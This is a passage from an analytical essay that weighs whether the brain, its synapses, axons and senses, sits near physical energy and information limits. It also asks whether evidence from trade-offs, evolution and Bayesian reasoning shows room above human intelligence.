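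The critics reply that physics doesn't require analogue multiplication. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers only has to erase 16 bits, which takes about 0.3 electronvolts instead of thousands. Cannell objects that the many switches and wires in a real digital multiplier each lose energy.

A synapse's apparent efficiency depends almost entirely on which of these tasks we assume it performs. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) estimates that each synapse in the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, per second. At about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per molecule, that is roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per second. By Cannell's figure, a typical synapse handles one signal every two seconds, so each signal uses about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. The table compares this energy with the minimum needed for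 five possible tasks.

| What the synapse does with one signal | Least energy (joules) | Actual energy ÷ least energy |
|---|---|---|
| Erases one bit, at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 13 million |
| Multiplies two 8-bit numbers digitally, at the Landauer limit | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 800,000 |
| Switches one bit reliably and loses all its energy | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 250,000 |
| Multiplies with 5-bit analogue precision | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1,600 |
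| Multiplies with 8-bit analogue precision | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 25 |

Yudkowsky's half a million falls between the second and third rows, and Cannell's view fits the last. Cannell accepts that a synapse would be wasteful by many orders of magnitude if it performed only a one-bit operation, but thinks it clearly does more. That seems right, since synapses store information and change with experience. The case for 8 bits is weaker. *Brain Efficiency* cites measurements of about 5 bits for average synapses in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Each bit of precision a synapse doesn't need cuts the minimum energy by a factor of four. Cannell replies that the most precise synapses account for most of the total.

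Levy and Calvert's audit is another reason to doubt the higher estimates. Cannell calculates that the brain's synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt, but Levy and Calvert find that the cortex uses only 0.1 watts for computation. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they categorize energy use differently and the audit's figure leaves out the rest of the brain. Still, the minimum can't exceed what the brain actually uses, which favours the bottom of Cannell's range or something below it.

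Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about 1 nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron, and assumes that a signal loses at least one bit's worth of energy in each tile. Sending a bit one millimetre then takes at least 10 to 100 femtojoules, which matches measurements of wires on computer chips. The brain has about a billion metres of fibres, each carrying 10 bits a second, so by this estimate its wiring needs at least another 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell concludes that the brain, which uses about 10 watts, is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

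The physicist who posts as spxtr thinks this misapplies the Landauer limit, which is a cost per erased bit and not per nanometre of wire. Signals don't travel by hopping from one electron to the next, so the electron's wavelength has no special role. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces spxtr's counterexample, a 100-metre coaxial cable of a type that engineers can buy. With small corrections to the arithmetic, it goes like this:

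1. At a frequency of 5 gigahertz, about 8% of the power that enters the cable comes out at the other end. If 1 watt goes in, 0.92 watts turns into heat.
2. Thermal noise in the cable is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ watts, so the signal that arrives is three billion times stronger than the noise.
3. The standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel is bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal/noise). With a bandwidth of 5 gigahertz, the cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second.
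4. Dividing the heat by the bits and by the length gives about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

This is less than a hundredth of the lowest value that Cannell's model allows. According to spxtr, wires on chips use more energy because of engineering constraints, and the match with Cannell's formula is not evidence of a law.

Steven Byrnes, who also took part in the debate, explained the error in the tile model. Copying a bit takes energy because two memories that could have held any of four combinations (00, 01, 10 or 11) end up with only two (00 or 11). In a short wire, the voltage rises at almost the same time along the whole length. The different parts never held different bits, so the number of possible combinations doesn't fall, and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for each tile.

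The contest's organiser, who had given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical during the debate and now thinks the tile model is probably invalid. The organiser claims only a layman's understanding of the physics, so this change of mind matters less than the cable calculation. If that calculation is correct, Cannell's figure for wiring can't be a physical limit.

However, the cable doesn't show that a brain could be wired to use much less energy. It is about as thick as a thumb and relies on metal, which cells can't grow into wires. Unlike a cable or a row of tiles, an axon regenerates the pulse along its length with fresh flows of ions. In the terms used earlier for the eye, spxtr's argument is about the device limit and doesn't establish how far brains are from the materials limit for living tissue.

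Cannell's more modest claim is that the brain is near the "Pareto frontier" for practical 10-watt computers, where any improvement in speed, size or energy use makes one of the others worse. Cannell estimates that running the same circuits a thousand times faster would take about 10 kilowatts. The claim may well be roughly true of conventional hardware, but even the comparison with computers is uncertain, because Cannell puts the graphics chips of 2021 within a factor of about 100 of their limit, while Ma and Guo put modern computers a factor of a billion from theirs.

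### Noise, energy and the thickness of axons

The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin has a different reason for thinking that neurons have little room to improve, and it doesn't depend on the Landauer limit. As Laughlin (2013), in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, puts it, neurons are devices with a low energy density, which restricts how quickly and how cleanly they can signal. Blowflies illustrate the cost. *Brain activity and cognition* reports Laughlin's finding that one bit of visual information costs a blowfly about 10,000 ATP molecules, which is some 300,000 times the Landauer limit. (The paper also gives the cost as 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, but that would be more than half a million ATP molecules, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.)

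A neuron that signals at a higher rate needs a thicker axon. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a rule that an axon's volume and energy use rise with the square of its transmission rate. Doubling one axon's rate therefore quadruples its volume and energy use, whereas adding a second axon at the original rate only doubles the total. Sending information slowly along many axons takes less space and energy, which helps to explain why brains contain so many slow fibres.

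Thinner axons would save space and energy, but noise limits how thin they can be. The channels that produce a pulse are single protein molecules, and heat occasionally makes one open by accident. The resulting current barely changes the voltage in a thick axon, but its effect grows as the axon gets thinner, roughly as the thickness to the power −3/2. If one open channel shifts the voltage by half a millivolt in an axon 1 micrometre thick, it will cause a shift of about 16 millivolts in an axon a tenth as thick. That is about enough to start a pulse, which would affect the next neuron just as a real signal does.

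Aldo Faisal, John White and Laughlin simulated this in 2005 and found that axons thinner than about 0.1 micrometres would fire so many accidental pulses that they would be useless for communication. The thinnest axons anatomists find are about that thick. This is some of the best evidence that part of the brain has reached a limit, because it compares a calculated bound with a measured size, as the best studies of the senses do.

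The limit applies only to axons that make pulses with such channels. The metal wires on modern chips have no channels and are several times thinner than 0.1 micrometres. A brain could still improve by having more axons, or thicker and faster ones, if it had the room and the energy. Doubling the brain's power from 20 to 40 watts would take about 400 more kilocalories a day. That could have been a serious burden for our ancestors, but many people now unintentionally overeat by more than that.

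### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed how fast people process information and found that typing, moving, perceiving and memorising all run at about 10 bits a second. They estimated that the senses gather information at about 10⁹ bits a second, a hundred million times faster.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains that the lower figure is the rate at which a person removes uncertainty about the outcome of a task. For typing, this is characters per second multiplied by bits per character. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. Each character of English carries only about 1 bit because the preceding text makes it predictable, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Random letters would carry 4.7 bits each, but people type them much more slowly.

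Memory gives a similar result. A Rubik's cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible positions, so specifying one takes about 65 bits. Someone who memorised a scrambled cube in 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded would take in about 12 bits a second.

If such different tasks really share the same low rate, human thought may have a limit, contrary to the argument about intelligence. But physics doesn't impose that limit on neurons, since Cannell cites measurements of single neurons that transmit up to 90 bits a second, nine times the rate of a whole typist. Any bottleneck must come from how the brain is organised or from the body it controls. Jiang notes that brain rhythms have similar speeds in mammals of very different sizes, and discusses a proposal that muscles set the pace, because muscle proteins have changed little during evolution.

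The comparison between 10 and 10⁹ also exaggerates the gap, because the two figures count different things. The figure for the senses includes every detail the receptors pick up, while the figure for behaviour includes only distinctions that matter to the task. A driver's eyes take in a whole street, but deciding whether a traffic light is red, amber or green takes at most 1.6 bits. A good visual system should discard detail that the task doesn't require.

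Jiang's main reservation is that the measure leaves out much of the work of controlling movement. The brain and spinal cord have to control the force and position of every finger, but pressing a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing to the typist's score. If the typist also had to choose among eight levels of force and eight timings for each key, every keystroke could carry 6 more bits, and at the same speed the rate would rise from 10 to 70 bits a second. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube likewise counts as a single choice, even though it takes precise coordination of both hands. Jiang adds that the estimates all come from people acting through a natural body, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought inside the brain. Zheng and Meister doubt that there is one, and joke that a brain implant with a huge number of channels might eventually let people communicate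 as fast as a telephone call.

A low information rate doesn't mean poor thinking. A grandmaster and a beginner who each take three minutes to choose among 30 chess moves both produce at most 5 bits, or about 0.03 bits a second, regardless of how good their moves are. The rate is just as unhelpful for judging energy use. At 20 watts and 10 bits a second, the brain uses 2 joules per bit, nearly 10²¹ times the Landauer limit, but only because the bit count leaves out nearly all of the brain's work.

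### Efficient parts and the algorithm they run

Even if Cannell is right that every synapse operates with almost the least possible energy, the brain could still be performing far more operations than it needs to. A computer can find a name in an alphabetical list of a million by checking the entries one by one, which takes 500,000 comparisons on average. It can also start in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat, which takes about 20. The second method would need only a twenty-fifth of the energy even if each of its comparisons used a thousand times as much.

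A comment on the prize contest makes a similar point about brains. Engineers can state exactly how many multiplications a chip performs each second, because they can give it pairs of numbers and count the correct answers. "Synaptic operations" have no comparable definition in terms of results that can be checked outside the brain. A brain performs something like 10¹⁴ of them each second, yet a person may need several minutes to multiply two long numbers. Even if each operation were perfectly efficient, the person would still be a very inefficient calculator.

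*Brain Efficiency* leaves aside the brain's learned software, but elsewhere Cannell argues that this software is probably good too, because evolution shaped the brain's hardware and its learning methods over the same period. Cannell adds that artificial neural networks became much more capable when engineers made them larger, which suggests that brains and machines have found similar and fairly good ways to learn. Cannell calls this argument softer and less quantitative than the one about hardware.

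The argument from evolution is stronger for neurons and the basic ways they learn, because these are hundreds of millions of years old. Whatever lets people do algebra or plan a voyage is far more recent. The resemblance between brains and artificial networks doesn't settle the matter either, because two similar methods could both be far from the best.

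## Whether the difference shows room above human intelligence

Rods in the eye count photons almost perfectly, while elite chess players still blunder in endings that textbooks explain. This may be because evolution had far longer to work on the eye than on the mind. But some other possible causes would produce the same difference even if human intelligence could rise no further.

### Why some senses come closer to their limits

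A limit may be easier to recognise in a sense organ. Wilson, in *Constraints on Sensory Processing*, notes that the ways organisms cope with constraints are clearer in the senses than elsewhere in neuroscience, because the function of sensory systems is "particularly transparent". A rod has one quantity to measure, the number of photons, but nobody can name a single quantity that planning a voyage should maximise. This explains why scientists find near-perfect performance mainly in the senses, but not why any sense performs so well. *E. coli* also has one quantity to track, yet in shallow gradients it gets only about 1% of the available information.

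The senses are also much older. Vertebrates have had eyes for about 500 million years, while language is probably less than two million years old. Selection can be very slow. If each copy of a gene variant raises fitness by 0.1%, the ratio of copies with the variant to copies without it grows by a factor of 1.001 per generation. Going from one copy in 10,000 to half of all copies takes ln(10,000)/0.001, or about 9,200 generations, which is some 230,000 years for humans. (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, give this figure for a recessive mutation, which helps only people with two copies, but that would take about ten million generations.)

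A recent ability may therefore still improve, but an old one isn't always close to its limit, even when the task is simple. Following chemicals is a simple task, and bacteria have probably done it for longer than animals have existed, with generations that can last less than an hour. *E. coli* still falls far short of the physical limit.

Good parts may also be easier to evolve than good arrangements of parts. Once a mutation improved rhodopsin, every rod could make a billion copies of the better molecule. But the genome can't specify each connection in a brain, because it has only about 3 billion letters, each worth at most 2 bits, and a brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, or more than 16,000 for every bit. Selection can improve the parts and the rules by which they connect and learn, but much of the remaining detail has to come from experience.

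We should then expect brains with excellent parts that still reason badly. The axon fits this expectation, since Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* says it may be at or close to its physical limit. *E. coli* fits less well, because it makes thousands of copies of its receptors and still loses most of the information. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* points out that receptors for different chemicals share the same arrays and that each type weakens the response to the others, which may explain part of the loss.

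Another possibility is that further improvement brings little benefit. Endres cites Berg and Purcell's calculation that receptors covering 1% of a bacterium's surface would bring it within a modest factor of the sensing limit. A typical *E. coli* cell gets only about 0.01 bits of information per second in a centimetre-long gradient, but it climbs almost as fast as that information allows. An ideal cell would climb several times faster, so this explanation works only if the extra speed is worth little to the bacterium.

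The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian argues in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* that adding brain cells probably brings smaller and smaller gains in intelligence. This doesn't mean that extra intelligence becomes less useful, and there is little sign that it does within the human range. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life for 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Higher ability was associated with better results on most measures, and a curve explained on average only 0.1% more of the variation than a straight line.

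Selective publication may also explain part of the contrast. Suppose biologists test 20 senses and find 5 near their limits. If reviews mention all 5 but only 3 of the other 15, a reader will conclude that 63% of senses are near their limits, when the true figure is 25%. This bias barely weakens the argument for room above human intelligence, which needs only a few genuine cases. It is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the senses to argue that evolution usually reaches the limit.

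### Hills and Hertwig on trade-offs

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argue that humans aren't more intelligent because, beyond some point, improving one ability does more harm than good. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* summarises their account. Scientists can improve a mouse's memory by making its brain produce more of one type of receptor, but Hills and Hertwig know of no natural population with this change. They reason that if better memory were purely beneficial, a change this easy to produce would probably have evolved.

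Sometimes the harm appears within the same task. Suppose that someone is searching for ideas, finds a share 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) of the ideas on one topic in *t* seconds, and needs 5 seconds to switch to another topic. The average rate of finding ideas is

(1 − e^(−0.6*t*)) / (*t* + 5).

A person who gives up on a topic after 1 second finds 7.5% of its ideas per second, including the time spent switching. Staying for 2.9 seconds raises the rate to 10.4%, and staying for 10 seconds lowers it to 6.7%. The best time to switch is when the rate of new ideas from the current topic falls to this overall average. A drug that lengthens attention would therefore help a person who gives up too soon and harm one who already switches at the right time.

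Drug experiments have found similar patterns. Hills and Hertwig cite a study in which modafinil, which promotes wakefulness, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines helped low scorers on a word-association test but made high scorers worse. But unusually low scores tend to rise when people repeat a test, and unusually high ones tend to fall, so such results are convincing only if they differ from results with a placebo.

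Other drawbacks affect a different ability or another part of the body. High doses of caffeine can cause anxiety and worsen fine control of the hands. People with a large working memory, which holds information in mind for immediate use, often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian whose memory seemed to have no limit, found faces hard to remember because their expressions kept changing. These cases are suggestive, but we can't conclude from one man that better memory generally makes faces harder to recognise.

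Hills and Hertwig also cite a hypothesis that selection for intelligence among Ashkenazi Jews made inherited diseases such as Tay-Sachs more common. This is weak evidence, because the Ashkenazi population descends from a small number of founders, and chance alone can make disease genes common in such a population.

The study of 48,558 people found no sign that more intelligent people do worse in other ways, though we might expect them to if intelligence had large drawbacks. *Adverse Childhood Experiences, Neurocognitive Functions, and Long-Term Mortality Risk* cites a combined analysis of 16 studies in which each additional standard deviation of childhood IQ was associated with a 21% lower risk of death. Ability also doesn't seem to stop mattering for creative work above some threshold. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes research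 on mathematically gifted young people that linked their early aptitudes to later patents, publications and tenured jobs.

These findings are evidence against higher intelligence having large drawbacks in modern life, but they don't refute the trade-off account. A household with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger house and a bigger car. Across a city, however, people with bigger houses also tend to have bigger cars, because they are richer. Similarly, people in good general health might have both sharper minds and longer lives, even if any mutation that improved the mind would harm the body in some way.

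The studies also didn't measure success in the conditions under which the brain evolved. A university degree, for example, doesn't by itself lead to more surviving children.

### Why an optimum need not be a ceiling

Even if trade-offs fully explain the level of human intelligence, that level could be far below any hard ceiling. Suppose a body has 100 units of energy to divide between memory and attention, and each ability's score is the square root of the energy it receives. If both matter equally for fitness, the best split is 50 units each, which gives each a score of 7.07. Moving 10 units from attention to memory raises memory by 0.67 but lowers attention by 0.75, so selection would reverse the change.

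But if memory became twice as important, the best split would give it 80 units and a score of 8.94. With 200 units of energy, both scores could reach 10. The original scores maximized fitness under a particular budget and set of needs, but neither was the highest possible.

The constraints on the human brain and the demands on it have both changed since it evolved. Bostrom and colleagues suggest asking why any proposed improvement to the body or mind hasn't already evolved. For a brain that uses more energy, the answer may be that food used to be scarce. Caesarean sections have made a large head less dangerous at birth, and many jobs now reward hours of attention to a page more than constant alertness to predators. Bostrom and colleagues are more cautious about drugs that reduce sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists don't fully understand its other functions.

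Sometimes evolution can't reach a better design even when the tradeoffs haven't changed. The human appendix may be an example. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so selection may be unable to remove it in small steps. Evolution probably could not build some useful things at all, such as a silicon chip.

The best length of time to spend on one topic doesn't set a limit on thinking either. A mind that did everything twice as fast, including switching topics, would do best to move on after about 1.5 seconds and would find ideas twice as quickly. Hills thinks a "supermind" is unlikely ever to exist. That may be true of minds with the same trade-offs as ours, but Hills and Hertwig's evidence comes from people and other animals, so we can infer little from it about machines without those trade-offs.

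### How much missing signs can prove

The argument for room above human intelligence relies on the fact that nobody has seen signs of a limit. Bayes' rule shows how much this should change our minds:

odds of room afterwards = odds of room before × P(no sign if there is room) / P(no sign if there is a ceiling).

The probabilities in these examples are illustrative. Suppose someone starts with even odds that human reasoning has room to improve. Nobody can state the limit for reasoning in general, so nobody would know what a sign of the limit looked like. The chance of seeing no sign might be 99% if there is room and 95% if people are already at the ceiling. The ratio of these chances is 1.04, so seeing no sign raises the probability of room from 50% to only 51%.

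The result is very different for a task with a known limit, such as judging whether a pattern of random dots is symmetrical. If people performed at that limit, a good experiment would probably show it, so the chance of seeing no sign of it might be only 10%. If they fell short, that chance might be 95%. The ratio of 9.5 raises the probability of room above human intelligence from 50% to 90%. A sceptic who started at 20% would end at 70%, compared with 21% when nobody can state the limit.

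When a limit is known, we can also measure how far people are from it. In the dot task, people's best efficiency was about 50%, which leaves room for improvement, but not the vast amount that some writers imagine.

Elite chess players' blunders prove that they fall short of perfect play, but not that better brains are possible, because the best possible player made of neurons might blunder too. If these blunders had a 99% chance of occurring when better brains are possible and a 90% chance when they aren't, observing them would raise the probability that better brains are possible only from 50% to 52%. Millions more games would not help much, because they would measure the blunder rate more precisely without showing what neurons could achieve.

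### Does a perfect rod imply a near-perfect mind?

Selection does not bring every trait close to its physical limit. The primate retina discards many of the single-photon signals that rods provide, and a bumblebee's muscles turn most of its food energy into heat. These examples weaken the argument, which some people make, that the mind should be near its limit because selection shaped it and also perfected rods. That argument would be reasonable if selection brought most traits close to their limits.

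Excellent rods are also likely whether or not minds are near a limit. Suppose the chance of excellent rods is 90% if selection was strong enough to perfect minds and 75% if it wasn't. Learning that rods are excellent would then raise the probability of a near-perfect mind from 50% to 55%. Learning about *E. coli* should lower it again.

Some writers have better arguments that human intelligence is near a maximum. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, model how quickly a signal can reach any of the brain's connections:

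1. If a brain has M synapses and each unit connects to I others, a signal needs about log M / log I steps to reach any synapse.
2. Each step takes about 2 milliseconds.
3. More connections need more wiring, which makes the brain larger. Its diameter grows roughly as the cube root of I, and signals cross it at about 10 metres per second.

In a brain with 10¹⁵ synapses and 10,000 connections per neuron, a signal needs about four steps and has to cross 10 centimetres. Cochrane and colleagues estimate that this takes 20 milliseconds. With only two connections per neuron, the brain would be tiny, but a signal would need 50 steps and take 101 milliseconds. If every neuron were connected to every other, the brain would be 100 metres wide and a signal would take 10 seconds.

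Without rounding, their formulas give 17.5 milliseconds for the human brain and a minimum of 14.6 at about 900 connections. Any number of connections from 100 to 10,000 gives a time within 20% of the minimum, so changing that number alone would gain little. Thicker axons carry signals faster but take up more space, and a larger brain needs proportionally more blood vessels. Cochrane and colleagues conclude that the brain is within 10% to 20% of its absolute maximum. But elsewhere they place it 20% to 30% below the optimum, which they say a brain of twice the volume would reach.

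This argument is useful for understanding wiring, but much less so for understanding intelligence. Cochrane and colleagues define intelligence by how much stored information a system can compare with its situation in a given time, and how fast new information arrives. They deliberately leave out whether the brain uses clever methods, so a grandmaster and a beginner with similar brains count as equally intelligent. They also repeat the myth that people use less than 10% of their mental capacity. If that were true, there would be enormous room for improvement without any change to the hardware.

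In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles argues instead that selection for intelligence stops at the human level. Once brains become complex enough for shared concepts, culture can hold large groups together. Miles thinks natural selection then has nothing left to act on, so no species anywhere can evolve to be much smarter than we are.

But culture can create selection as well as weaken it. After people began keeping dairy animals, selection favoured adults who could digest milk, and Bostrom and colleagues report that about 35% of adults can now do so. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) give much broader evidence in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*. They looked for gene variants that became steadily more or less common because they affected survival or reproduction. According to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural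 selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, the study combined DNA from 15,836 ancient people and 6,438 modern ones.

Stewart-Williams reports in *Recent human evolution in Europe* that selection during the past 14,000 years favoured some variants associated with intelligence. This finding is hard to reconcile with Miles's claim that selection had nothing left to act on. It doesn't show that ancient people were less intelligent, because selection may have favoured these variants for other reasons, and their effects may have been different in societies without schools.

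Even if Miles were right about selection, human intelligence wouldn't be near a physical limit. If selection stopped as soon as culture began, human intelligence would be close to the minimum that culture requires. Miles also predicts that intelligent aliens would have an average IQ of about 100, but 100 is the number that test designers assign to the human average.

### Room for which minds?

"Room above human intelligence" can mean room for better human brains, for other kinds of biological brain, or for any physical system.

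Differences between people are good evidence that human brains could be better. The best person at a task shows that a human brain can do it better than everyone else's does, though training may account for some of the gap. There is also reason to think that human brains could improve beyond today's best. The brain accounts for about 60% of a newborn's energy use, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the energy for slightly more growth before birth or in infancy might now be available.

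The cited correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability would mean that size accounts for only 16% of the variation, and later research has found a weaker relationship. A somewhat larger brain might therefore help only a little, and the correlation doesn't prove that greater size causes greater ability.

It is harder to tell whether a very different biological brain could do much better. One reason to think it could is that evolution seems to have tried only a few designs. Wilson describes an analysis of 131 mammal species in which the size of nearly every major part of the brain closely followed the size of the whole. Blind mole rats still have remnants of the brain areas that process vision in other mammals, although hearing has taken over much of the space. If every mammal has to modify the same inherited plan, there could be a better plan that none of them can reach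 by small steps.

Any brain made of neurons is limited by slow signals, noisy axons and the space that blood vessels take up. Cochrane and colleagues argue that a tenfold improvement would require faster axons, faster synapses, shorter pulses and better cooling all at once. That is a serious obstacle to better hardware, but it doesn't rule out a brain that learns better methods with the same hardware.

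Biologists can look for exceptional *E. coli* cells that come close to the sensing limit. Looking for exceptional people would tell us much less about the limit on reasoning, because nobody has calculated it. An exceptional mathematician shows that ordinary brains aren't at the limit, but we can't tell how close the mathematician is to it.

The evidence for room above human intelligence is clearest for physical systems in general, because machines already outperform people at chess and have solved problems that defeated mathematicians for decades. Wilson notes that artificial systems escape many of the constraints on biological ones, and even Cochrane and colleagues expect silicon to keep improving after brains have stopped. This evidence doesn't depend on the senses, since chess programs would beat every human player even if rods wasted half the photons they absorb.
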